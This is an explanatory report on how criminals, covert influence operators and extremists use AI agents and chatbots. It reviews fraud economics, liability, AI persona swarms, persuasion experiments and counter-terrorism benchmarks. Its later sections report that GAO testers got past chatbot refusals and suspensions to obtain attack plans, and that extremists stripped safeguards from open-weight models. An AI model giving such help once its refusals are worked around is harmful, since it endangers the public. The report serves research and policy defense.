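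The density *d* will fall if many fraudsters do the same thing, because people who receive ten false approaches a week become suspicious and those who have already lost their savings cannot pay again. Profits per contact should then fall, although the number of attempts may keep rising until the last ones barely cover the 5 cents each costs. Laundering also limits how much a gang can take. A gang that contacted 10 million people at the rates above would have to move 2,000 payments totalling $3 million, and agents don't supply the accounts to receive them.

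### What the loss figures can show

Europol calls fraud the fastest-growing area of organized crime. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, puts fraud losses in the EU at $64.1 billion in 2025. A total for one year can't show whether losses are rising or why.

Losses reported by the public in the FBI's annual internet-crime reports were about $4 billion in 2020, $10 billion in 2022 and $16.6 billion in 2024. They rose by about $6 billion both in the two years before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and in the two years after. The earlier increase must have had other causes, which could also explain much of the later one. Europol points to cryptocurrency investment schemes and to criminal services that anyone can hire. Changes in how many victims complain also affect the total.

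These figures don't show how much of the rise is due to AI. Victims seldom know whether a person or a program wrote to them, and the totals are grouped by type of crime, such as investment fraud, rather than by the tools used. As with the American court filings, there is no unaffected group for comparison. The documented cases are tiny compared with the totals. If each of the 25,000 people on the dating apps had lost $100, the total would be $2.5 million, about 0.015% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2024. AI companies detect only some of the fraud on their own systems, so the true share is certainly larger, but nobody has measured it.

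The data also stop at 2024, before most of the agent cases. A sharp effect of cheap conversations would show up in the figures for 2026 and later, but would still be hard to separate from the existing trend.

### Does AI mainly speed up existing crime?

Some investigators and security researchers see AI mainly as a way to commit familiar crimes faster. Anthropic's 2026 report supports this view, since the attacks it describes relied on stolen passwords, neglected updates and deceptive messages. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* describes an attacker who used AI to develop and test tools in June 2026 while people still directed the operation. Europol expects AI to lower barriers to entry, but treats automation and AI largely as a source of future threats.

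Observers disagree about how far criminals have adopted agents. In June 2026 a witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that attackers were experimenting with them. Two months later, SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) reported that Flashpoint, a threat-intelligence company, had concluded the opposite. Flashpoint found more than 22 million posts that mentioned criminal AI toolkits, but these posts are talk and advertising, which may greatly exceed actual use. Flashpoint also sells protection against such threats. The FBI's alerts from November and December are better evidence that agents had become part of real attacks by the autumn.

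The claim that the techniques are old is mostly right, but the French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw and got into at least four websites with it. Anthropic says that no operation in its report depended on an entirely novel technique, which is consistent with this case if the flaw was new but of a familiar kind. Even so, finding new flaws used to be specialist work, and here one person with a political grievance did it.

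Speed can also determine whether an attack succeeds. A security team that needs eight hours to respond would stop an intrusion that takes two days, but not one that takes three hours. The FBI notes that ARTEX sets off plenty of alarms but often finishes before anyone can react. Lower costs also make more victims worth attacking, as the clinic example shows.

The evidence suggests that agents have so far increased the number of attempted crimes, and probably the success rate against neglected systems, more than the severity of each crime. Anthropic reports that people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Total losses could still be far higher, because expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate and the severity of each crime.

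### Who is guilty when an agent picks the means

Criminal law usually requires both a guilty act and a guilty mind, such as the intent to steal. An agent may commit the act, or pay someone to commit it, without having a mind that a court would recognize. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines what happens when an agent hires people through online labor platforms. One such platform, RentAHuman, already lets agents post jobs for people, and these have included taking photographs, attending meetings and delivering a Pepsi in Barcelona. The site is closer to an experiment than to a working labor market, and some users call it a scam.

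Under the innocent agent principle, a person who unknowingly helps to commit a crime is not guilty of it, and the person who used them is responsible. For example, if a fraudster sends a courier to collect an envelope from a victim, and the courier believes it contains documents, the fraudster is guilty of theft and the courier is not. When an AI agent sends the courier, guilt depends on what the agent's user intended and what the courier knew.

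| | The hired person knows it is a crime | The hired person does not know |
|---|---|---|
| The user intended the crime | Both can be guilty | The user can be guilty |
| The user intended something lawful | The hired person can be guilty | Perhaps nobody |

Krook and other scholars call the last cell a responsibility gap. For example, a user might tell an agent to recover a debt, and the agent might pay a stranger to remove the debtor's car, telling the stranger that the car belongs to the user. The agent can't be guilty because the law treats it as software, and the developer could not have foreseen the particular act.

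The criminals in the documented cases belong in the top row, where existing law works fairly well. The person who extorted 17 organizations intended extortion, even if Claude chose which files to threaten to publish. Letting the agent choose the targets is not much of an excuse either. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990, the intent to gain unauthorized access need not concern any particular computer. Under a law like that, not knowing where the agent would attack would help the operator in the Unit 42 case very little.

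Proving guilt is the bigger obstacle. Krook considers a user who stays anonymous, and a user who gives a goal to a team of agents that then hire people. In both cases someone may be legally guilty, but the police would have to trace the instruction back through several agents, platforms and payments. The hired person is the easiest to find but may know nothing about the crime. A false claim of ignorance is hard to disprove when the only instructions came from a program.

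An agent could also encourage a crime. Under English law, a person who encourages a crime is an accessory and can face the same charge as the offender, and a few approving words can be enough. In 2021 a man with a crossbow entered the grounds of a royal residence, intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot praised his plan. The court convicted him in 2023 but did not decide whether the chatbot or its maker bore any responsibility. Krook argues that a human who said the same things would probably have been guilty.

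To close the gap, Krook proposes strict liability, which means guilt without proof of intent, for users and hired workers who ignore commonly known risks. Deliberately getting around an agent's safeguards would be a separate offense that requires intent. Developers would face strict liability for harm to the public at large. Krook rejects punishing the agents themselves because it would be impractical.

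Strict liability would make users more careful about what they let an agent buy and whom they let it hire. But people could also be convicted of a crime because of a software error they could not have prevented. Couriers and other low-paid workers are the least able to check whom they work for. Much depends on which risks count as commonly known, which is hard to settle while agents change every few months.

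Liability for developers raises a similar problem. The developer of ARTEX said it was for authorized testing, withdrew it after reports of abuse, and denied responsibility for crimes that others committed with it. A strict rule might make the developer guilty anyway, along with the makers of other tools that companies use to find their own weaknesses. If the rule required intent, probably none of them would be guilty.

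## How covert groups could use agents to sway opinion

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to change beliefs or behavior while hiding who is behind it. Governments run many of the known ones, but firms for hire, party supporters and lone activists run them too. These groups used to need staff who could write in the right language, keep dozens of false identities consistent and answer strangers at all hours. An agent that can hold a fraudulent conversation for 5 cents can hold a political one for about the same price.

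### The argument about swarms

Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated the same messages on a schedule, and platforms found them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. Agents can behave less alike. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

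- They keep lasting identities and memories.
- They work toward a shared goal while varying their tone and content.
- They adapt in real time to the way people and platforms respond.
- They need little human oversight.
- They can operate on several platforms.

An AI persona that remembers past conversations could chat in a gardening group for months before mentioning a referendum. Its operator could tell farmers that the referendum threatened their land and tell students that it threatened to raise their rents.

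The Internet Research Agency was a Russian state-backed operation that people ran by hand. During its 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues accept that the agency also wanted to spread doubt and distrust, but they think the cost and slowness of human labor held it back. One person with agents could run thousands of personas, test many versions of a message and keep the ones that worked.

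Schroeder and colleagues argue that people base their opinions more on what their peers seem to believe than on evidence. If the same view comes from apparently unconnected people in several communities, it looks like the majority view. Some real users then adopt and repeat it alongside the fake accounts.

Covert groups could do some kinds of harm without changing anyone's mind. Thousands of AI personas could harass a journalist until she stopped publishing. Fake websites could fill the internet with text that later AI models learn from, and a pro-Russian network called Pravda already seems to do this. People who know that many accounts are fake may also stop trusting the real ones. All these harms are conditional, and they seem most likely on platforms that reward engagement more than authenticity.

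### What operators have done so far

In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues reported in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They divide AI-enabled operations into four levels.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | Writes, translates and varies messages | Run the campaign |
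| Coordinated personas | Maintains many accounts with different identities | Direct most of what the accounts do |
| Adaptive campaigns | Changes messages and targets in response to engagement | Supervise less |
| Goal-revising swarms | Changes its own intermediate goals and divides up the work | Very little |

The fourth level is speculative. Mixed operations will probably come first, in which AI drafts and translates while people supply local knowledge, credible accounts and judgment. Influencers or ordinary supporters could pick AI-written drafts, edit them and post them under their own names, making a centrally run campaign look like a popular movement. AI models still perform worse in many African languages than in English, which limits what attackers can automate in those languages but also weakens moderators' tools.

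The documented operations by non-state actors mostly fit the first two levels. Anthropic traced one to an Istanbul technology company that sold an election-manipulation service aimed at Malaysia. The service used census data and millions of voter records to profile voters in all 222 constituencies. It ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X and a fake news site that republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets without crediting them. Its operators also invented dossiers about an opposition politician. Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign spread into real communities.

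In Bangladesh, one person used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories supporting the Awami League, which has been out of power since 2024. The stories became videos for rural viewers with limited literacy. The system ran with very little supervision, but it produced fixed batches of stories and had no personas talking to viewers, so it was far from a swarm. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for the work, and no sign of an audience beyond the channels that carried the videos.

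A third network had about 70 fake local news sites and more than 250 commenting accounts. It published 318 articles on the Democratic Republic of Congo, mostly in support of the country's government. In September 2025 its sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of one another, which drew Anthropic's attention.

A commercial service that Anthropic exposed in 2025 relied more on conversation. According to The Hacker News (2025), its 100 personas on Facebook and X engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts and promoted moderate views that suited European, Iranian, Emirati or Kenyan interests. The operators cared more about keeping the accounts going for a long time than about spreading posts widely.

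Firms for hire also work for governments. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts that probably belonged to a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The company's staff posed as Americans and complained that data centers were raising electricity bills. OpenAI reported no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own accounts. That finding is more believable because OpenAI needs data centers and might have gained by exaggerating the threat.

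Like the reports on cybercrime, these reports contain more information about methods than about success rates. The most effective swarms would be the hardest to notice, especially if they ran on open-weight models.

### How well AI persuades in conversation

The best evidence on persuasion comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations, each with an AI or a human, without being told which. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, talked for a median of 14 minutes with a persuader who argued for it, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table shows how many points each group of humans moved people beyond the control chat's effect, and how much further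 AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, practicing against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

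The last row comes from a separate estimate, so its lead isn't strictly comparable with the others. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments outperformed the average AI by more than chance would explain.

AI's advantage came mainly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. A persuader's inaccuracy had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied.

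A covert persona that answers strangers with 300 words in under a second reveals that it is an AI, and participants rated the slowed AI as more human. An operator who wants to stay hidden therefore has to slow the AI down, which removes most of its persuasive advantage over people and leaves it about as persuasive as a coached champion debater. That is still a large gain for a small group that could never hire such debaters, and the group can run thousands of these conversations at once.

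The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a professional fundraising firm. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and AI by 21.3 pence. The stake was small, so the result may not carry over to a vote or a large gift.

Most of the effect faded. At a follow-up in September 2026, a median of 10 months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. An agent can return to the same person every month, but nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

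### Attention as the limit

The participants had agreed to take part and the researchers paid them, whereas an influence operation has to find people who will talk to it. Suppose an operation messages a million people and 1% of them hold a full conversation. If the AI moves those 10,000 people by 12.9 points each, average opinion across the million shifts by about 0.13 points, and about 0.02 points remain ten months later.

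In this example, doubling the number of people who reply does as much as doubling the effect of each conversation, but the number of people reached seems easier to change. Hackenburg and colleagues cite work by Ben Tappin, one of their co-authors, which finds that the number of people who see a message varies far more than its persuasiveness does. They also cite research by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues on how existing attitudes and scarce attention have limited lasting changes of opinion. AI doesn't obviously remove either limit. Platforms can also block accounts that fail identity checks. People may dismiss arguments that they think a machine wrote, but this seems unlikely to limit persuasion much, since one study found that labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

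On this view, the supply of propaganda was never the main constraint. The 2016 Russian campaign fits this view at least as well as it fits the swarm argument. If 1% of users saw most of the content, more content might have reached only the same 1%. The documented AI operations also support this view, since most produced a great deal of content but found few real readers.

But agents do most of the work of talking to the people who reply, as they do in fraud. Ten thousand conversations of 14 minutes would take a human team about 2,300 hours. A tiny effect across a whole electorate could still matter in a close local contest, or among the few hundred members who choose a party's candidate. Hackenburg and colleagues add that cheap persuasion could equally help small charities and grassroots campaigns compete with richer rivals.

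### Manufactured agreement

Defenders of the swarm argument can reply that agents supply both content and social proof, meaning signs that other people already agree. Someone who never reads a post may still notice that it has thousands of likes. Users of the Malaysian service could set how many artificial views an account should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for a million views for the prime minister's account.

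False agreement misleads because people treat each account as separate evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that ordinary users are right 60% of the time. If ten unrelated users support the claim, the odds that it is true rise to about 58 to 1. If one ordinary user controls all ten accounts, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, and if that person doesn't care about the truth, the accounts provide no evidence.

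Fake agreement online can also reach people who are offline. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, and radio remains the most widely used source of news in much of the continent. But Schroeder and colleagues point out that the connected minority includes many journalists, officials and teachers. If these people mistake fake agreement for public opinion, they may repeat those views on the radio, where listeners can't see the accounts they came from.

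Some laboratory evidence suggests that AI can create social pressure. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people changed their attitudes more when an AI agent in the same discussion accepted the argument first than when it stayed unconvinced. The effect depended on the role the agents played, so adding more of them was not enough by itself.

### Can a quarter of a group change its norms?

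Social scientists have long suspected that a committed minority can overturn a group's habits once it is large enough, with estimates ranging from 10% to 40% of the group. Centola, Becker and colleagues tested this with 194 people in 10 online groups of 20 to 30 in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018).

In each round, the software paired group members at random and showed both the same picture of a face. Each typed a name for it, and the partners earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Participants saw only their own and their partner's choices, yet every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% to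 31%, a majority adopted it, and at 31% everyone did. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

The researchers' model explains why the change is sudden. In it, people remember about 12 recent partners and choose the name most of them used. If 15% of the group always uses the new name and nobody else has switched, about one person in 1,500 will by chance have encountered it at least seven times in the last 12 rounds. At 25%, about one in 70 will. Each person who switches makes the new name more common, so more people switch. In simulations with large populations, the threshold is about 24.3%. It rises when people have longer memories but stays well below half.

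AI personas resemble the confederates in that an operator can make them repeat the same position indefinitely. Otherwise, the experiment differs from a social network. Participants had no attachment to the old name and lost money whenever they failed to match a partner, while people's loyalty to political and religious views builds over years. When Centola and colleagues simulated a bias toward the established habit, the minority needed to be only slightly larger, but the moderate bias in their model may understate real conviction. They warn that 25% is not a universal figure. The experiment also mixed participants at random, while users of a social network mostly choose whom to follow and can block people who bother them.

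The most obvious obstacle on an open network is its size. To make up a quarter of a group, an operator needs one persona for every three real members, or 10 million personas on a platform with 30 million real users. The Malaysian service's 1,000 accounts would give each of 222 constituencies four or five if spread evenly. If they all joined one online community with 3,000 real members, they would make up 25% of it.

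A group's share of the messages people see may matter more than how many members it has. In a forum with 300 regular posters, ten personas that each posted ten times as often as the others would write a quarter of the messages, although readers might notice the same ten names everywhere. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people were less willing to adopt wording from partners they took to be AI, but this reluctance weakened in groups with a high share of agents. No experiment has tested the threshold on a real platform against people with settled opinions. If it holds anywhere outside the laboratory, opinion in local groups, professional forums and small parties is much more exposed than national opinion.

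## How extremists and terrorists could use agents

Covert persuaders mostly want votes or money. Some extremists want to kill people for their cause, and agents could help them too. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break this danger down with the same product that describes losses from crime:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

If the number of attempts and the share that succeed both rise by half, expected harm rises to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times its previous level, even if each successful attack does no more damage than before.

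The number of attempted attacks and the success rate don't always rise together. Suppose skilled extremists make ten attempts a year and 30% succeed, giving three successful attacks. AI then encourages ten beginners to make one attempt each, and 5% of those succeed. Attempts have doubled, but the overall success rate has fallen to 17.5%, and successful attacks have risen only from 3 to 3.5. If AI instead raised the skilled group's success rate to 45%, there would be 4.5 successful attacks with no new attackers.

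Kempkey and colleagues study how civil wars, insurgencies and other conflicts short of great-power war add to the risks from AI. Their terrorism chapter rates the likelihood of three routes by which AI or war could raise each factor as AI improves. It uses a British intelligence scale on which "unlikely" means roughly 25–35%, "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75% and "highly likely" 80–90%.

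| Route | Attempt rate rises | Success rate rises | Severity rises | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills passed on from war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI help with planning attacks | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI help with coordination between groups | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

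The ratings show how sure the authors are that a factor will rise, but not by how much. The authors also assume that non-state actors will get hold of capable AI. For the near term, however, they rate a rise in severity as unlikely on all three routes.

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns chatbots. Agents could also place orders, run accounts or hire people, so this evidence may understate what agents could do.

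### Who would try

People attempt an attack only if they want to, think they can succeed, and accept the risk of capture. AI does little to make people want to attack, but it can change whether they think they can succeed and whether they accept the risk.

Extremists have had manuals for decades, but a manual can't answer questions. A human mentor can, but any conversation with one might reach an informant. Kempkey and colleagues argue that AI combines the flexibility of a mentor with the secrecy of working alone. Broekaert and Clarke, who study the Islamic State, argue that tools that make planning easier are especially useful to the scattered followers of that group and al-Qaeda, because many of them act without orders or training.

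A commercial chatbot is less private than it seems, because the company can alert the police and investigators can read the company's records after an attack. If a plotter runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the company that released it cannot see how it is used.

Groups that want to keep their supporters also attempt fewer attacks, especially mass killings. A group that depends on local people for recruits, money and shelter may lose all three if it kills indiscriminately, however easy AI makes the planning. Lone attackers and apocalyptic sects have no such base to lose, and a private AI adviser would most help a lone attacker who has no mentor. We should therefore expect AI to add more small attempts by isolated people than large ones by established groups.

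### Recruitment by chatbot

Most people who join extremist movements do so through friends, family, religious communities or a persuasive recruiter. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from a Washington research institute, describes how a chatbot could do the recruiter's job. It could answer a lonely person's questions, confirm their grievances and keep in touch for months. One group affiliated with al-Qaeda has reportedly offered a guide to radicalizing recruits with chatbots, as well as workshops on making propaganda with AI.

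Agents would let extremists hold far more recruiting conversations than human recruiters have time for. Suppose one conversation in 5,000 produces someone willing to commit violence. A recruiter who can manage 20 conversations at a time would need about 250 rounds to find one such person. Agents that hold 20,000 conversations at once would find about four in a single round. Nobody knows the true rate, and it may be far smaller.

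There are good reasons to expect that agents would draw only a small share of people into violence. Most socially isolated people never turn to violence, and most people who see extremist material reject it. In the experiments on political persuasion, AI's effect on opinions about policy had mostly faded ten months later, and a willingness to kill is much harder to instill than a policy opinion. Jihadist groups also rely on religious authority, which their followers may not grant to a machine. By mid-2026 researchers had not documented an agent that took someone from first contact to an attack.

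Extremists can already get chatbots that will play this part, though. Tech Against Terrorism, a British organization that helps technology companies deal with terrorist use of their services, found that a self-described National Socialist had taken a model without safeguards, given it a persona and sold access to it (LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*). Two open-weight models refused to explain how to radicalize someone gradually, but copies with their safeguards removed answered. Another altered copy, small enough to run on a phone, gave advice on training a child for terrorism.

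A chatbot can also encourage violence without any extremist movement behind it. In 2021 a companion chatbot praised the crossbow attacker's plan. In March 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, what is known about how AI has changed extremists' abilities. The committee singled out agents because they could keep recruiting for long periods and adjust their approach with little supervision.

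### Between a plan and an attack

A plot fails if any one of its essential steps fails. Suppose a plotter has an 80% chance of making a workable plan, a 40% chance of getting the materials, a 30% chance of building something that works and a 50% chance of carrying out the attack undetected. The plot succeeds with probability

0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 4.8%

An adviser that made the plan perfect would raise the overall chance of success only to 6%. Doubling the chance of building the device would raise it to 9.6%. Help with a step can at most raise that step's chance of success to 100%, so advice helps least where people already plan well enough and fail at something else.

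Kevin Walsh, who directs technology audits at GAO, said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that a chatbot can't go to the store. He compared it to a travel agent that can plan a vacation, and added that an AI agent may one day make the bookings too. Agents could therefore help with purchases and research as well as planning. According to Kempkey and colleagues, agents still can't get past screening of chemical purchases on their own, defeat good physical security or place anything inside a guarded building.

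People who work together also find it hard to keep secrets. AI might help groups find partners and plan joint operations, but it does not create the trust they need. Iran spent four decades building its network of allied armed groups with training, weapons and money. Kempkey and colleagues think AI could make such alliances quicker to build by handling routine communication and logistics. They have the least confidence in this route because nobody has yet seen AI enable cooperation that was impossible before.

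### Hands-on skill and the laboratory trial

Advice may help less with skills that people learn through practice. A randomized trial in mid-2025 gave some of its 153 novices access to AI models for biology laboratory tasks, while the others had only the internet. Among those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

If the two groups were about equal in size, that is roughly four people against five, so the trial provides no evidence that AI helped novices finish the whole sequence. It also can't rule out a large effect. If AI had truly doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant.

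The result applies to beginners using mid-2025 chatbots, which ran on weaker models than today's and could not monitor a whole workflow as an agent might. No comparable trial with 2026 models has appeared, so the trial is better evidence about the difficulty of laboratory work than about current AI. It also doesn't show how much AI would help someone with training, who would be much more likely to finish the work.

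Two other studies of biological risk, both by the research organization RAND, differ in their findings. The first, a 2024 study cited by Kempkey and colleagues, found no statistically significant improvement in plans for biological attacks when people had a language model. The second, from December 2025, concluded that newer models could guide users through technical steps in developing biological weapons. The studies used different methods and measured different things, so the change in models is only one possible reason for the difference. Neither measured whether people could carry out the plans or technical steps.

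### Skills from war zones

Drug cartels in Mexico show how quickly a violent skill can spread without AI. They carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. The annual rate rose about a hundredfold in three years. The figures show that the cartels attempted far more attacks, but not how many succeeded.

Fighters learn some things better from one another than from a manual, such as how to operate under fire and how to respond when an enemy adapts. In 2025 Ukrainian counterintelligence was reportedly investigating cartel members who had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, but that training can't explain the earlier growth in cartels' drone use in Mexico. Ukraine also reportedly sent about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators to the Syrian rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham. The group had made its own drones since 2019,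 however, and the help seems to have played a modest part.

Kempkey and colleagues cite Thomas Hegghammer's finding that at most one in nine Western jihadist foreign fighters came home to take part in an attack plot. Plots that included a returning fighter were more likely to kill someone. Kempkey and colleagues expect time in war zones to make attempted attacks more likely to succeed but probably not more common, because training improves people's skills without giving them a new motive.

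Weapons that use AI may spread from battlefields as drones have, although nobody has yet observed armed groups acquiring AI capabilities this way. Armed groups may also learn from chatbots some of what an experienced fighter would teach them, and former members of one insurgent group say this has already happened.

### Armed groups that already use AI

Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) describes a researcher's interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist group in northeast Nigeria. They said the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 to operate captured weapons, make its bombs deadlier, study failed attacks and improve its secrecy. AI had also played an important part in how the group learned to arm drones. A former commander said that trial and error can kill, whereas "AI gives you accuracy."

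These accounts are the best evidence that AI has improved a terrorist group's operations. Boko Haram already had weapons, fighters, territory and experience, so it was more likely to be held back by a lack of knowledge. The same advice would be much less useful to a beginner with no materials or training. AI may therefore help established armed groups more than the isolated novices who dominate public discussion.

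But the accounts are self-reported, and former members may misremember or overstate how much AI contributed. The interviews can't establish how many attacks would have failed without it. Comparing records of Boko Haram's attacks before and after 2023 would be a useful check, though the Nigerian army's tactics and the group's weapons supply also changed over those years.

The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, used Claude Code to write guidance software for a rocket, according to the same article. This is a clearer example of agent use than any of the Boko Haram cases, but it doesn't by itself show that the rocket flew better. None of these uses has yet led to a catastrophic attack, according to the article.

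### Plots and attacks since 2025

In wealthier countries, most of the known cases involve one person and a chatbot.

| Case | AI's reported part | Evidence that it changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas vehicle explosion, January 2025 | The attacker asked ChatGPT about explosives and how to avoid the police | None. Nobody but the attacker died |
| Finnish school stabbing, May 2025 | A 16-year-old spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot | Unclear. The attacker stabbed three classmates, which takes no technical knowledge |
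| Delhi bombing, November 2025 | The charge sheet says the main accused used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn about making a device | Unclear. A court has to test the claim, and YouTube may have been enough |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, February 2026 | A victim's family blames ChatGPT in a lawsuit against OpenAI | An allegation by one side in a lawsuit |

ASIS International describes the Las Vegas, Finnish and Canadian cases, and CSIS describes the Indian one. Kempkey and colleagues add two 2025 attacks whose perpetrators used AI in planning, the New Orleans truck attack and the Palm Springs clinic bombing. They found limited evidence that AI gave any of the 2025 attackers a better result than older sources would have.

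The rising number of attackers who have used chatbots is weak evidence that chatbots make attackers more capable. As more people use chatbots, more attackers will have used one, just as most attackers of the 2010s had used a search engine. If half of all young adults ask a chatbot for advice every week, we should expect to find chatbot records on about half of young attackers' phones, even if the advice made no difference.

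In the Finnish case, AI may have had an effect that is harder to measure. A chatbot that helps a teenager rework a manifesto for months could strengthen their commitment without improving the plan. AI would then have raised the attempt rate but not the success rate. However, the months of writing could equally mean the teenager was already determined.

### Will chatbots help a would-be attacker?

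Several groups have tested whether popular models give dangerous help when asked. These tests measure how well safeguards work, which affects both who tries to misuse the models and how well they succeed.

Tech Against Terrorism published the first edition of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in July 2026 and the second in October. For the second, researchers asked 162 models 627 questions that a terrorist would need answered, then ranked 134 of the models. Only two models, both from Anthropic, passed. LBC reports that about three in five would answer questions about planning a mass-casualty attack. Forty-one gave four or more answers that a terrorist could use without further information. Twenty-four gave a complete answer even when the user said they intended to commit terrorism.

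The worst performers were open-weight models whose safeguards someone had removed, often within days of release. But the benchmark counts every ranked model equally, whether it is an altered copy with 50 users or a chatbot with hundreds of millions, so the share of models that fail is a poor guide to what most people would encounter. Four answers out of 627, or 0.6%, are also enough to put a model in the group of 41. Those four may be enough for someone with one urgent question, but being in the group is weak evidence of how readily a model helps in general.

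Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes a test that the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN ran in November and December 2025. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning school shootings, assassinations or bombings of synagogues. Eight of ten popular chatbots were willing to help across 18 scenarios, and only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attacker. In a 2023 test by Gabriel Weimann and colleagues, which Kempkey and colleagues cite, chatbots gave relevant answers to 30% of the prompts about planning attacks. The two studies used different chatbots and measures, so comparing them doesn't show whether safeguards got worse.

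In spring 2026, GAO investigators tried to assemble whole attack plans by posing as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, without telling the companies. They randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario with an explosive device and many casualties, and two to an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. All four refused some requests, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got around these safeguards and had usable information from every chatbot in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

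GAO finished the report in October and released it on November 18, without the prompts, the methods or the names of the chatbots that produced each plan. Experts reviewed the results, and GAO judged the plans largely viable. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO concluded malicious people could have caused grave harm by carrying them out. Some answers contained errors, such as inaccurate maps, and the investigators did not test every instruction.

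The companies had reasonable objections. OpenAI said that GAO did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from what investigators supplied themselves, and the investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience. Anthropic questioned whether the test showed any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring an advantage in speed was outside its scope (IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026)). The test therefore shows that determined people can get such help from all four chatbots, but it does not measure how much the chatbots add to what those people could do without them.

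Four successes in four trials is also a small sample. Even if the trials had been independent and alike, a true success rate of 50% would produce four successes one time in sixteen. GAO acknowledged that the trials were too few for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between the companies.

Newer models may resist misuse better. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the requests that had produced 325 earlier responses, and it generally refused more often or gave safer answers, but nobody outside the company has verified this. Google noted that GAO had tested earlier models. But safeguards on the newest models can't prevent misuse of an older open-weight model that someone has already downloaded.

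The companies responded unevenly to the suspicious requests. One suspended the investigator's account only after testing had ended. Two removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not determine whether this was a safety measure or a fault. A company that removes dangerous text without reviewing the account may stop one answer without identifying the person who asked for it.

### How much worse each attack could be

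Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, according to CSIS. These methods are cheap and familiar, and they already cause the fear and publicity that terrorists want. Help from AI may lead to more of these attacks, or to a larger share succeeding, but it doesn't greatly raise the number of people one attack can kill.

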